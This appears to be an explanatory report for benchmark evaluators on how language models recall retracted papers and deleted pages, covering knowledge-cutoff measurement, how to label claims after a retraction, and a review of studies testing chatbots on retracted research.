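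*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) got earlier dates by asking models which way an economic outcome went in a given month. It asked most models 20 times about each month. A model's effective cutoff was the last month for which it still tended to recall an outcome. Among the twelve models that could do the task, the cutoffs ranged from December 2023 to October 2025. Seven of the twelve had an official date, and for five of those the measured date was three to eight months earlier. GPT-5.5's measured date was June 2025, and its official date was December 2025. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Jia's date is October 2024, four months before the one from Li and colleagues, partly because the definitions and tasks differed.

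A model's knowledge of some subjects can end long before its stated cutoff. Llama-3.3-70B has a stated cutoff of December 2023, and Pęzik and colleagues found that its knowledge of the news lasted until September 2023. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's accuracy on share prices, interest rates and similar figures fell to the level of guessing after mid-2021. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could have learned of a medical retraction should therefore measure its knowledge of medical news, which none of these studies does.

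Asking the model is not a good substitute. Qian and colleagues had GPT-5 choose the values of dated financial facts and, separately, choose them again while stating whether it knew each answer. It chose correctly for 61% of the facts it said it did not know, whereas guessing would have been correct for about 27%. GPT-OSS-120B misstated its own cutoff by two years.

### Why news of a retraction arrives late

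Retractions usually come long after publication, with a median delay of 21.3 months for retracted clinical trials. Articles and posts that repeat a paper's findings in that time stay online unchanged after the retraction notice appears, and a crawl made years later collects them again.

Even a well-maintained secondary source like Wikipedia is slow to catch up with retractions. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, matched the Retraction Watch database with records of the papers that English Wikipedia cites. They found 833 retracted papers cited on 900 pages, or 1,181 paper-page pairs, and checked the pages' revision histories to see when each citation appeared and what editors did about it.

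In 845 of the pairs (71.6%), the citation needed correcting. Editors had added 608 of these citations before the paper was retracted and 237 afterward without mentioning the retraction in the text. Shi and colleagues counted a citation as corrected only if editors removed it or added a visible warning to the article's main text. A note in the reference list did not count. They measured the time to correction from when the paper was both retracted and cited in the article.

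The median time to correction was 1,344 days, or about 3.7 years. When data collection ended in October 2024, 278 of the 845 citations (32.9%) were still uncorrected. The delay depended heavily on the field.

| Field | Median time to correction |
|---|---|
| Physical sciences | 228 days (7.5 months) |
| Social sciences | 724 days (2 years) |
| Health sciences | 1,846 days (5.1 years) |
| Life sciences | 2,720 days (7.4 years) |

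Wikipedia editors corrected citations of retracted papers faster after RetractionBot, a program that flags such papers in reference lists, had marked them. They were slower to correct citations of papers that other researchers had cited often, and those are probably also the papers whose claims appear most in a model's training data.

Pages with uncorrected citations had received over 250 million views by October 2024. This figure counts views of whole pages, and most of those readers may never have reached the citation. For a model's training, the number of copies matters more than the number of readers. Shi and colleagues also identified these pages with a rougher method, searching for words such as "retract" and "withdraw". The strict definition of a correction probably overstates the problem slightly, because a model can learn from a note in the reference list if its developer keeps reference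 lists in the training text.

Together with Cheng and colleagues' findings, this means a model can miss a retraction in two ways. Editors may not have corrected the Wikipedia page by the time the developer collected it. If they had, older copies on other sites could still outnumber the corrected one.

### Sorting retractions into three groups

An evaluator can still sort by date, provided the sorting leaves room for doubt. This requires the date of the notice, the earliest credible cutoff for the subject, and the latest date the training data could have reached. The earliest cutoff will often come from measurement. The latest date may be the stated end of the training data, or a later date if the developer discloses one or measurement suggests one. The evaluator also chooses a margin to allow for the time news takes to spread.

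| Group | Date of the notice | For a model answering from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Well before | Earlier than the earliest cutoff by at least the margin | It had a fair chance to learn of the retraction |
| Close | Between that point and the latest possible date | It may or may not have had the chance |
| After | Later than the latest possible date | It could not have learned of the notice |

The evaluator should report results for the middle group separately, because a mistake there could come from the model or from the timing. For the last group, the evaluator should check whether public doubts came before the notice. For example, the cheetah *Acinonyx kurteni* was in the news as a suspected fake more than a year before the journal retracted the paper.

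*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open models on 161 papers that journals had retracted before October 2023. The models' cutoffs, taken from developers' documents and a public list of suspected dates, were at least nine months later. Thelwall left this margin partly to allow for training data that was not completely fresh.

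One of the models was GPT-OSS-120B. *Re-Search* (2026) gives its stated cutoff as June 2024, and Pęzik and colleagues give it as July 2024. Counting back nine months from the end of June puts the line for "well before" at the end of September 2023, as in Thelwall's test. But Pęzik and colleagues measured an effective cutoff of early September 2023, which moves the line to early December 2022.

| Date of the notice | Using only the stated cutoff | Using the measured cutoff as well |
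|---|---|---|
| April 2017 (Wansink's soy study) | Well before | Well before |
| May 2023 | Well before | Close |
| February 2024 | Close | Close |
| October 2024 | After | After |

Using the measured date removes the nine-month margin for the newest papers in Thelwall's set. A paper retracted in late September 2023 would count as within GPT-OSS-120B's knowledge, although the model's knowledge of the news had already dropped off by then. For Gemma 3 27B, another of the three models, the measured cutoff of May 2024 leaves nearly eight months. The effect on Thelwall's results depends on how many of the 161 notices date from December 2022 or later, and could be measured by recounting without them.

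Nine months may also be too short. It is a little longer than the median delay on Wikipedia in the physical sciences, but the median in the life sciences is almost ten times as long. But a widely reported retraction can also reach a model through the news within days. An evaluator with enough papers should report results by years since the notice. If models recognise ten-year-old retractions no more often than one-year-old ones, timing is probably not the main problem.

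### When the cutoff is unknown

If the developer gives no cutoff date, someone else may have estimated one. *Re-Search* uses Jia's estimate of December 2024 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and marks it as an estimate. An outside estimate is better than no date, but Jia's is based on economic questions and may not hold for medicine or physics.

A better option is to run a small test in the relevant field. The evaluator collects events nobody could have predicted, such as drug approvals or prize winners, from the months around the retractions and asks the model about them with search turned off. If the model answers correctly about most events from the month of a retraction notice but misses the retraction, the cutoff is a weak explanation for the error. If it gets none of the events right, the retraction belongs in the "close" or "after" group. The evaluator should also record the exact model version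 and test date, because a company can update a model without changing its name.

If even this is impractical, the release date of an open model is a firm upper limit, since nobody can add to its training data after people have downloaded it. A notice from after the release goes in the "after" group, one from many years earlier can reasonably go in "well before", and everything in between should stay in "close". For a model available only through a company's own service, the test date is the safer limit.

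## Deciding what a retraction or deletion says about the claim

Suppose a model repeats a finding that a journal retracted well before the model's cutoff. Before marking the answer, the evaluator has to decide what the retraction means for the finding, and the retraction notice alone rarely settles this. The finding may be refuted, meaning someone has shown it to be false; unsupported, meaning no good evidence for it remains; or independently supported, meaning other sources still back it.

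### Setting the withdrawn source aside

The evaluator should first write down the exact claim. "A 2012 study reported that catchy names get children to eat vegetables" is still true after the retraction, because the study did report it. "Catchy names get children to eat vegetables" is a claim about children, and it needs evidence. Benchmark questions are often ambiguous between these two kinds of claim.

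Next, the grader sets aside the withdrawn source and checks the remaining evidence. If good evidence still favours the claim, the claim is independently supported. If the evidence clearly points the other way, the claim is refuted. If there is no evidence, or too little to tell, the claim is unsupported.

For a measured effect, the 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) offers a rough test. An interval entirely on the claimed side of "no effect" supports the claim, and one entirely on the other side refutes it. An interval that includes "no effect" usually leaves the claim unsupported, unless it is narrow enough to rule out an effect of the size claimed.

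The remaining evidence has to come from different data. In *The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications*, Bakker, Theis-Mahon and colleagues (2023) examined 286 reviews and guidelines that cited pharmacy papers after their retraction. Of the 324 citations, 43.2% were favourable, and only 20.4% mentioned the retraction. A recent review that endorses a claim may therefore be repeating the retracted paper, so the evaluator has to trace the claim back to a study that collected its own data.

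Studies that no journal has retracted can also be unreliable. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (Mo, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of trials of ivermectin, the antiparasitic drug that some doctors tried against COVID-19. The review screened the trials for retraction, missing registration, missing ethics approval and implausible results. It excluded more than 40% of the candidate trials, and the rest showed no clear effect on deaths.

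### What each reason implies

According to Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*, the grounds for retraction in COPE's 2025 guidelines include unreliable findings, fabrication, plagiarism, duplicate publication, unethical research, compromised peer review and undisclosed major conflicts of interest. Only some of these bear on whether a finding is true. Bakker and colleagues use a scheme that separates scientific distortion, such as errors and invented data, from ethical misconduct and administrative mistakes. They note that ethical misconduct does not necessarily invalidate a paper's findings.

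| Reason for retraction | What it means for the claim | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The finding may be wrong, or nobody may know the correct result | A corrected analysis |
| Fabricated or falsified data | The paper is no evidence at all, but the claim could still be true | Other studies of the same question |
| Plagiarism | Copying a finding does not make it false | The original work |
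| Duplicate publication | The finding has one source where it seemed to have two | The first publication |
| Ethics breach | The data may be sound, but the journal no longer stands behind the paper | Other studies |
| Manipulated peer review | Nobody independent may have checked the work | A new review of the paper, or other studies |

Fabrication refutes a claim directly only when the claim is about the fabricated object. The fake skull of *Acinonyx kurteni* was the only evidence for the species, so the forgery invalidates the species. A faked drug trial doesn't refute the claim that the drug works, because the drug still exists and may or may not work.

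A duplicate or plagiarised paper is only as reliable as the original, which may also need checking. For example, the original paper from 2000 still supports Brian Wansink's soy study, but that paper comes from a researcher with many other retractions.

A retraction for manipulated peer review is harder to interpret because the papers involved vary so much. A paper mill, a business that sells fake manuscripts, may have invented the whole paper, but an honest author's paper can also end up in the same batch of retractions. Retraction Watch reports that COPE now recommends that editors offer such authors a new review before the retraction notices appear.

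Most recent retractions were made mainly for reasons that do not directly concern the finding. *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), an analysis by the large publisher MDPI, classified each 2025 retraction by its most serious breach. Compromised peer review and paper mills accounted for 43%, and citation abuses, such as authors citing one another to inflate their scores, for 23%. Manipulated images or data accounted for only 15%.

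Counts that allow several reasons per paper give different results. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, analysed 46,087 retractions from 1997 to early 2026. Concerns about results or conclusions applied to 39.2%, plagiarism to 30.8%, concerns about data to 25.5% and concerns about peer review to 22.7%. The 39.2% is high largely because of the publisher Hindawi, which retracted thousands of papers in bulk. Concerns about results or conclusions applied to 92% of its 11,486 retractions, and without Hindawi the share falls to about 22%.

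Among reasons for retraction, RetractBASE's *2025 insights*, drawn from an open database of more than 130,000 records, puts fake peer review at 16.6%, data and image manipulation at 10.9%, plagiarism at 6.8%, ethical issues at 2% and methodological flaws at 1.9%. No single set of percentages is right for every benchmark, because they depend on the field, on a few mass retractions and on whether each paper is assigned one reason or several.

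"Misconduct" is too broad a category for labelling claims. *Retractions in Rheumatology* attributes 75.3% of 381 retractions to misconduct and 14.9% to data errors without misconduct, but its misconduct category includes authorship problems and duplicate publication as well as invented data. *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* attributes 87.3% of retractions to misconduct, or 66.9% when Hindawi's 2023 mass retraction is excluded.

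Sorting by keyword is a sensible way for an evaluator with thousands of papers to decide which to read first. Shi and colleagues searched the retraction reasons in the Retraction Watch database for "falsification", "manipulation" and "misconduct" to find fraud, and for "error", "contamination" and "unreliable" to find mistakes. But a search for "misconduct" will also return papers whose findings nobody has questioned.

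The notice often gives no usable reason. Publishers may write vaguely to avoid legal liability, according to MDPI's analysis. In Oppenlaender's data, 9,526 of the 10,094 retractions by IEEE, an engineering society, are tagged as having notices with little or no information. In these cases the evaluator can only set the paper aside and label the claim using the other evidence.

### What happens to medical conclusions without the retracted trials

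Medicine offers the best evidence on how far conclusions depend on retracted studies, because researchers routinely combine the results of trials and others can redo the calculation. The largest such test is the VITALITY study, *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (*BMJ*, April 2025). Xu, Fan and colleagues started from 1,330 retracted randomised trials in people and searched for systematic reviews (which gather all the studies on a question) that had used the trials' data.

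They found 847 such reviews, containing 4,095 meta-analyses. A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials into one estimate, usually a weighted average:

pooled effect = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

The pooled effect is an average of the trials' effects that gives more weight to more precise trials. Suppose three trials find effects of +6, −1 and −2, with weights of 2, 1 and 1. The pooled effect is (12 − 1 − 2)/4 = +2.25, so the treatment seems to help. If a journal retracts the first trial, the pooled effect of the other two is (−1 − 2)/2 = −1.5, which suggests harm.

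Xu and colleagues first tried to reproduce each published result from the original data and succeeded for 3,902 meta-analyses. They then removed the retracted trials and recalculated the results using the same methods.

| What changed | Meta-analyses | Adjusted share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 392 | 8.4% | 6.8% to 10.1% |
| Statistical significance | 692 | 16.0% | 14.2% to 17.9% |
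| Both | 218 | 3.9% | 2.5% to 5.2% |
| Direction, significance or both | 866 | 20.6% | 18.5% to 22.8% |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 659 | 15.7% | 13.5% to 17.9% |

The shares are a little lower than simple division gives (392 out of 3,902 is 10.0%) because the researchers adjusted for trials and reviews that contributed many meta-analyses. A result counts as statistically significant here if its P value is below 0.05, meaning that if the treatment made no difference, a result at least as extreme would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

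The odds of a change in direction were 2.6 times as high for meta-analyses with 10 trials as for those with 20 or more. Results about harms changed direction more often than results about benefits (11.6% versus 8.0%), probably because side effects are rarer and fewer trials report them.

The 8.4% figure is not the share of retractions that overturn a finding. Only 312 of the 1,330 trials had entered any of these meta-analyses. The study has no estimate for the other 1,018, some of which may have been the only trial of their question. In the meta-analyses, the retracted trials typically made up only a sixth of the total, so most of the evidence remained after they were removed.

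If the pooled result changes when a retracted trial is removed, the result depended on that trial, but this doesn't show that the trial was wrong. A result can lose significance simply because fewer patients are left in the calculation, and an estimate close to zero can change direction after a tiny shift.

Many of the most dramatic changes probably reflect lost evidence rather than reversed findings. In 205 of the 4,095 meta-analyses, journals had retracted every trial, and Xu and colleagues treated these as a special case of a change in direction and significance. For example, one meta-analysis compared droperidol, a drug against nausea, with a placebo. All eight trials that reported dizziness were later retracted, so it has no evidence left on whether the drug causes dizziness. If the 205 were reproduced at the same rate as the rest, about 195 of them are among the 3,902 reproduced meta-analyses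 and account for half of the 392 changes in direction and nearly nine in ten of the 218 changes in both direction and significance. Among the meta-analyses that kept at least one trial, only about 5% would have changed direction, and under 1% would have changed in both.

Graders will therefore label claims "unsupported" much more often than "refuted". The remaining four-fifths of the claims are not necessarily independently supported, because a meta-analysis that found no clear effect both before and after the removal also counts as unchanged.

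Xu and colleagues also asked whether the reason for retraction mattered. Where the retracted trials had data problems, the direction changed in 8.5% of meta-analyses, against 8.0% where they had none. The second figure may be a copying mistake, because all three results for that group, with their confidence intervals, are identical to those for meta-analyses of benefits, a much larger group. Working back from the overall 8.4% also gives about 8%, so the reason for retraction may well make little difference. If so, the effect of removing a trial depends mostly on how much other evidence there is, and an evaluator can't predict it from the retraction notice.

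The last part of the study traced the use of the changed results in medical practice. The 218 meta-analyses came from 68 reviews, and 157 guideline documents had summarised evidence from those reviews. These guidelines did not necessarily give wrong advice, because a guideline can cite a review without using the result that changed. In another of the study's examples, a review had found more nausea with droperidol than with a rival drug, granisetron. The difference disappeared when 16 of the 19 trials were removed, but the guideline that cited the review had not used that finding.

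Smaller studies disagree about the size of the problem. Bakker and colleagues cite one in which removing retracted papers made no significant difference to a sample of 229 meta-analyses, and another in which it altered more than half of 22. VITALITY is the better guide, at least for medicine, because it includes 3,902 recalculations. Its percentages may not hold for psychology or engineering.

### Contested retractions

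Authors sometimes reject a retraction and sue the journal. By February 2024, the publisher Sage had retracted three papers about mifepristone, a medication that ends early pregnancy. One was a 2021 study of emergency-room visits in the 30 days after an abortion among patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. According to Retraction Watch's *Papers used by judge to justify abortion pill suspension retracted* (2024), a judge had cited it in ruling that a group of anti-abortion doctors could sue over the drug's approval.

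Sage objected that the authors had declared no conflicts of interest, although all but one had ties to organisations that campaign against abortion, as News From The States reported. The outlet's *Anti-abortion researchers take legal action over retracted studies* reports that the retraction notice also cited faulty assumptions, serious mistakes in the analysis and a misleading account of the results.

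The authors reply that they stated their affiliations in the manuscript, and they call the retraction an ideological attack. Ten of them sued in 2024, alleging that Sage applied inconsistent standards because it saw them as "pro-life". By September 2026 the dispute was nearing an arbitration decision, with a conference due that month, according to Retraction Watch's *Lawsuit over retraction of abortion pill papers heads toward arbitration decision* (2026).

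The arbitration concerns Sage's conduct, so a win for either side would not show whether mifepristone sends more women to hospital. An evaluator should also separate the complaint about the authors' affiliations from the complaint about errors of analysis. The affiliations are a reason to read the study with more care, but they don't make its figures wrong. The alleged errors do bear on the figures, and other researchers can check them.

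Until someone has done so convincingly, the evaluator should leave the paper out and label the claim using the other research on the drug's safety. If that research doesn't settle the exact claim, the evaluator should label it "unsupported" and note that the authors contest the retraction. The label is a judgement about the available evidence, so the evaluator doesn't have to decide whether Sage treated the authors fairly.

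Legal pressure can also be used to seek a retraction. A defamation suit demanding that the publisher Elsevier retract a paper was moving closer to trial in August 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026). A retraction that follows from a lawsuit needs the same scrutiny as any other. Retractions are rarely reversed. Oppenlaender counted 98 reinstatements, 86 of them at Elsevier, compared with the 46,087 retractions. Rechecking contested items whenever the answer key gets a new version is therefore enough.

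### Deleted and rewritten pages

An evaluator can usually learn even less from a deletion than from a retraction. Some journals remove papers without publishing a notice, which *Predicting retracted research* calls "stealth retraction". The ACM, a society for computer scientists, keeps its removed works in a private archive, so outsiders cannot check what it contains. Deletion is not unusual among retracted papers. In Oppenlaender's data, 12% of IEEE's retractions and 13% of Elsevier's are tagged "Removed".

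A journal can delete an article for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy, as a recent case from New Zealand shows. In August 2025 the *Journal of the New Zealand College of Clinical Psychologists* published psychologist Mitchell's peer-reviewed article *He Wero Ano* (2025), which disputed claims that science and psychology in the country are racist. The journal deleted it ten months later. Retraction Watch reports that the college had decided the article could perpetuate harm to Māori, the country's indigenous people, and conflicted with the college's values. Mitchell says that nobody has shown the article's ideas to be wrong. Waatea News' *Peer-Reviewed, Then Pulled* (2026) adds that the editors had asked the college's council for guidance before the removal.

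The journal's editors had already addressed the article's content in a separate notice, *Correction to: Mitchell* (2025). They quoted the law on health practitioners and pointed out that two of the profession's standing documents treat Te Tiriti, the 1840 treaty between Māori and the British Crown, as a foundation of ethical practice. An evaluator can use this correction to check the article's accuracy because it names documents that anyone can read, while the deletion provides no further evidence.

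The general rule is that a missing page is not counter-evidence. A short calculation shows why:

odds after deletion = odds before × (chance of deletion if true / chance of deletion if false)

Suppose a claim has a 90% chance of being true, or odds of 9 to 1. If the owner deletes pages in a redesign, true and false claims are equally likely to be removed, so the odds stay the same. Even if the owner is twice as likely to delete a page when its claim is false, the odds fall only to 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. If the owner says the page was wrong, the evaluator should assess that explanation like any other evidence.

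Evaluators should also distinguish recommendations from data on official pages. Suppose a new government changes its health policy, and the health ministry rewrites its page on a screening test. The old page gave the recommended age for the test and the number of people who die of the disease each year. The ministry sets the recommendation, so a new one makes the old answer out of date, and the evaluator should add a date to the question. The number of deaths does not depend on policy, so if the ministry removes it without publishing new data, the old figure is as reliable as it was before for the year it describes.

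A dated archived copy can show what a page contained on a given day, and whether the benchmark's authors copied it correctly. Two copies can show between which dates the text changed. Archived copies cannot show that the text was true, or why the owner changed it. For example, the archived copy of *He Wero Ano* on Zenodo, a public repository, is enough to establish what Mitchell argued, but not whether Mitchell was right.

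If the deleted page was the only source, the evaluator should look for a copy first. When the page was deleted for reasons unrelated to accuracy, the copy is as reliable as the page was, and the answer key can cite it. For a weak source, it is safer to name the source in the question, for example "According to the town's website in 2019, when did the library open?" If there is no copy and nobody else recorded the fact, the claim is unsupported and the evaluator should exclude the question from the score.

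A page may be removed for privacy reasons because what it disclosed about someone was true. COPE (2020), an earlier version of the retraction guidelines, listed libel and privacy among the legal grounds, separately from unreliable findings. Checking whether the fact is true would not resolve the privacy problem, and archiving it in the answer key would repeat the harm. The evaluator should ask whether a benchmark should test that fact at all, and will usually do best to drop the question.

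### Choosing the label

| What the evaluator finds | Label or action | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Good evidence from other data supports the claim | Independently supported | The other source and the date of the check |
| The remaining evidence clearly contradicts the claim, or the claim was about a forged object | Refuted | The contrary evidence |
| The remaining evidence is missing, weak or in conflict | Unsupported | The reason for the retraction and where the evaluator searched |
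| The retracted paper copied an earlier one that still stands | Judge the earlier paper | Both papers and how they are related |
| The authors dispute the retraction | Label by the other evidence and add "contested" | Both positions and the state of any legal case |
| The page is gone, for reasons unrelated to accuracy, but a dated copy exists | Keep the answer and cite the copy | The date of the copy |
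| The page is gone and there is no copy or other source | Unsupported, and out of the score | When the page was last seen |
| The owner removed the page for privacy | Drop the question | Only that the item was dropped for privacy |

The claim that ACE inhibitors, a class of blood-pressure drugs, help patients walk further is an example of "refuted". A 2016 review of four trials had found a gain, although its confidence interval included no effect. When Xu and colleagues removed the retracted trials, the remaining two showed a loss, and the whole interval was below zero. The claim is refuted on this evidence, but only two trials support that verdict, so the entry should give their number and the evaluator should search for trials from after 2016.

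A study of a psychological treatment for depression reported an improvement that should be labeled "unsupported". Reviewers found statistical anomalies in the study, and the journal retracted it in December 2025 because the author had not provided the raw data, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal retracts depression treatment study*. Nobody has shown that the improvement was false, but outsiders cannot confirm it. The author says she later obtained the data and offered them to the journal but never heard back, so the label should come with a note that she disputes the journal's account. Whether the treatment works in general is a separate claim, which other trials might support.

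As an example of "independently supported", consider a question about what New Zealand's law on health practitioners requires of the authorities that regulate them. Suppose the answer in the key is that they must set standards of cultural competence, including for respectful interaction with Māori, and the only citation is a page on the psychology journal's website. If the journal deletes that page, the answer is still supported because the requirement is in section 118 of the law. The evaluator can keep the answer and cite the law instead.

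## Testing how models handle retracted papers

After labelling the withdrawn claims, an evaluator asks a model about them. Since 2024, researchers have asked models to grade retracted papers, judge claims taken from them, say whether a journal has retracted a given paper, pick the retracted papers out of a list, and answer research questions. Each study counts something different as an error, so the same behaviour can score well in one study and badly in another.

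### Naming and endorsing

A model names a retracted paper when it mentions the paper, and endorses it when it presents the paper as reliable evidence. Whether naming is a mistake depends on the question. If a user asks which 1998 paper started the scare about the MMR vaccine and autism, the right answer is Andrew Wakefield's paper in *The Lancet*, and a good reply adds that the journal has retracted it. If the user asks for reliable research on the causes of autism, the same paper is a bad answer unless the reply warns about it. Several of the studies below either don't distinguish naming from endorsing or have been quoted as if naming were always an error.

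### Judging quality and truth

The first test by Thelwall and colleagues examined retraction indirectly. They ranked 56,705 retracted or doubtful articles by how often news sites, Wikipedia and social media had mentioned them, and kept 217 of the top 250. A model's training data is most likely to cover a retraction when the paper is famous. They then gave GPT-4o mini, a small version of ChatGPT, each article's title and abstract and asked it 30 times to grade the research on the British government's scale of one to four stars.

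A report is counted as wrong in this test if it grades an article without mentioning the article's problem. All 6,510 reports made this error. Almost three-quarters of the articles averaged three stars ("internationally excellent") or more.

This result is weaker evidence against the model than it seems. About three in ten of the articles had been corrected, replaced or merely questioned, and a human reviewer could fairly grade a corrected paper without mentioning the correction. The researchers didn't ask the model about retractions, so its failure to mention them doesn't show that it had never learned of them. They also didn't grade any sound articles for comparison, so the test can't show whether the model gave retracted papers lower grades without saying why.

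For two further articles, the researchers accidentally submitted the retraction notice as the abstract. The model gave these articles average scores of 1.01 and 1.13 stars, so it did take a retraction into account when the notice was in its input.

In the second test, the researchers presented each of the 61 claims from retracted articles, such as "Green coffee extract reduces obesity", to the same model ten times. They left out papers that journals had retracted only for duplication or ethical violations.

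| What the model replied | Share of 610 replies |
|---|---|
| True, or largely true | 43.8% |
| Supported by research | 9.5% |
| Partly true, or true in some contexts | 13.0% |
| Debated or uncertain | 11.0% |
| Not established or not supported | 21.6% |
| False | 1.1% |

The usual summary, that the model affirmed the claims two-thirds of the time, combines the first three rows. Without the "partly true" replies, the share is 53%. The boundaries between the rows are also blurry. The two people who sorted the replies reached a kappa of 0.598 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the first author settled the differences.

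The model affirmed the claims two-thirds of the time, but its error rate could be lower. The researchers could show only one of the claims to be false, the one about the cheetah *Acinonyx kurteni*. If other research supports some of the rest, "true" was the right reply to those. For an unsupported claim, the best reply is that the evidence is uncertain or missing, which the model gave about a third of the time. The evaluator would have to label all 61 claims to calculate an error rate from the table.

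For five claims, all ten of the model's replies expressed doubt. All five claims were about health, and three were about COVID-19. The training data may have included a lot of criticism of these claims, or OpenAI may have trained the model to respond to them cautiously.

Thelwall and colleagues graded the replies by what was known when they asked, in September 2024, although the model's stated cutoff was almost a year earlier. They argue that users care whether a paper stands now. The choice of date hardly matters here, because only eight of the 217 articles (4%) first attracted serious public criticism after the cutoff, and only three of the 61 claims came from papers that journals retracted after it. Dropping those three claims would leave the affirmation rate between 64% and 70%. The choice would matter much more in a test that used mostly recent retractions.

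### Recognising a retraction from memory

In 2026, Thelwall took 161 retracted papers and asked three open models, which could not search, whether a journal had retracted each one. A "no" counted as an error. GPT-OSS-120B recognised 29 of the papers as retracted (18%), Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B recognised 19 (12%).

The prompt probably lowered these figures. It included the instruction to answer "from its title and abstract", and many replies said that the text provided gave no sign of a retraction. A model that follows the instruction literally will use only that text, not what it learned about the paper in training. Thelwall noticed this pattern but did not test another wording.

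The models did have some information about the retractions, though. All three answered "yes" for 14 papers, compared with an expected count of about 0.5 if their answers had been unrelated. At least one model recognised 36 of the 161 papers (22%), so retractions recognised by one model tend to be recognised by the others.

Models are also better at recognising that a paper has been retracted than at explaining why. Their detailed explanations were usually partly or entirely wrong. Gemma 3's explanation for the retraction of a famous superconductivity paper was reproducibility problems and fabricated data. According to *Nature*'s notice, the paper misdescribed where the materials came from, how the researchers measured them and how they processed the data. Thelwall counted such replies as correct because the yes-or-no answer was correct. Evaluators can't rely on the explanations to determine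 whether a finding is refuted or merely unsupported.

Some of the failures may come from the models' training data. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, looked for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models, and found about 12,200. An AI model checked a sample of 145 and found no mention of the retraction anywhere in the collection for 79% of them. A model trained only on peS2o could not have learned about most of these retractions. News stories and web pages presumably provide some of the missing information for famous papers like Thelwall's, but much less for obscure ones.

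Thelwall also measured false alarms, cases in which a model wrongly labels a paper as retracted. He asked the models the same question about 34,070 papers from eight MDPI journals. They produced 55 false alarms when the prompt included the full text (40 from GPT-OSS-120B and 15 from Gemma 3) and 28 when it included only the title and abstract. Some came with an invented retraction notice. In one, the model made up a journal, a volume number and three earlier publications that the paper had supposedly copied.

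The false-alarm rate in the full-text check was 0.11% among the replies that Thelwall could use. Another 46,968 replies, nearly half of the total, were missing or did not follow the required format, and the rate could be higher among those.

Even with a false-positive rate this low, most warnings can be wrong if retracted papers are rare. Suppose a collection of 100,000 papers includes 100 retracted ones, and a model performs as the three models did on average with titles and abstracts. It would flag 15 of the retracted papers and about 57 of the sound ones, so roughly four in five of its warnings would be false.

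The two sets of papers are also hard to compare, because the retracted ones were among the most discussed in the world and the sound ones were ordinary journal articles. A model that associates public controversy with retraction would do well on both sets but would wrongly flag a controversial paper that was sound.

### Sorting a reference list

Konradin Metze, a researcher at the State University of Campinas in Brazil, and his colleagues chose unretracted papers that were much harder to tell apart from the retracted ones. According to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, they gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references and asked which had been retracted. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with more retractions than anyone else. Another fifty were Boldt papers that had not been retracted, and 32 were by other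 people called J. Boldt. An author might similarly ask a chatbot to check a reference list before submitting a manuscript.

The chatbots were graded on two kinds of error, missed retractions and false alarms. On average, they found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's sound papers and about 4.5% of the papers by other authors named Boldt. Each chatbot therefore averaged about ten false alarms and fewer than 25 correct flags, so at least three in ten flags were wrong.

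The fourfold difference between the two false-alarm rates suggests that the chatbots relied partly on the author's reputation or research topic. They presumably flagged Boldt's retracted papers more often than his sound ones, although "fewer than half" is too vague to tell by how much. If so, they must have used something else too.

Boldt's record also shows why the label "sound" needs a date. Retraction Watch's *Now, 240* reports that journals were still retracting his work in 2026, including eight papers that one anaesthesiology journal retracted in February. Some of the fifty "sound" papers may have been retracted since Metze's team compiled the list. A flag that counted as a false alarm in 2025 could be correct today, so anyone reusing the list has to check all fifty again.

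About three months later, the researchers retested seven of the chatbots with the original prompt and a shorter one. The chatbots had first sorted each paper as retracted or not retracted, but this time they added a middle category, describing a paper as "worth double-checking", for example. Metze called this useless in practice, and it is if the chatbot puts half the list in that category, but a short list of papers to check could save an author time. The grader should count these replies separately and report the results both with and without them.

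### Answering research questions

In the remaining studies, researchers asked chatbots and research tools for information that happened to be in a retracted paper. The difference between naming a retracted paper and endorsing it matters most in these studies.

In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) turned the conclusion of each of 93 retracted stem cell papers into a question of the form "Which study concludes that…?" They put these questions to ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The correct answer to each question is the retracted paper it was based on, and the researchers say a good model should find most of these papers.

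| Out of 93 answers | ChatGPT | Grok 3 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on a retracted paper | 74 | 69 | 1 |
| Pointed out the retraction | 46 | 32 | 0 |
| Relied on one without pointing it out | 28 | 37 | 1 |
| Invented a reference | 5 | 15 | 82 |

If every use of a retracted paper counted as an error, DeepSeek would come out far ahead with a single one. In fact it did worst, because it made up a reference in 82 of its 93 answers. The fairer measure is the share of the retracted papers that a model presented without a warning, which was 38% for ChatGPT and 54% for Grok. (The article's text gives slightly different counts in places. It once puts Grok's total at 53, but this can't be right, because Grok and ChatGPT had 59 papers in common.)

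*Dead Science Walking* (2026), a paper on AI systems that carry out research, cites the study's results without the question that produced them. It presents as evidence of a weakness the finding that the three models used 84 of the 93 retracted articles. However, 84 is the number of papers that at least one model used, and for this question a higher number is better. The same paper proposes a citation score that makes the right distinction, counting a retracted work only when a system uses it as support without a warning.

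Yao and colleagues also asked the models about 20 sound papers from the same journals and years as 20 of the retracted ones. None of the models called any of them retracted. With only 20 papers, though, a model that wrongly flags 14% of sound papers as retracted would still make no mistakes about one time in twenty.

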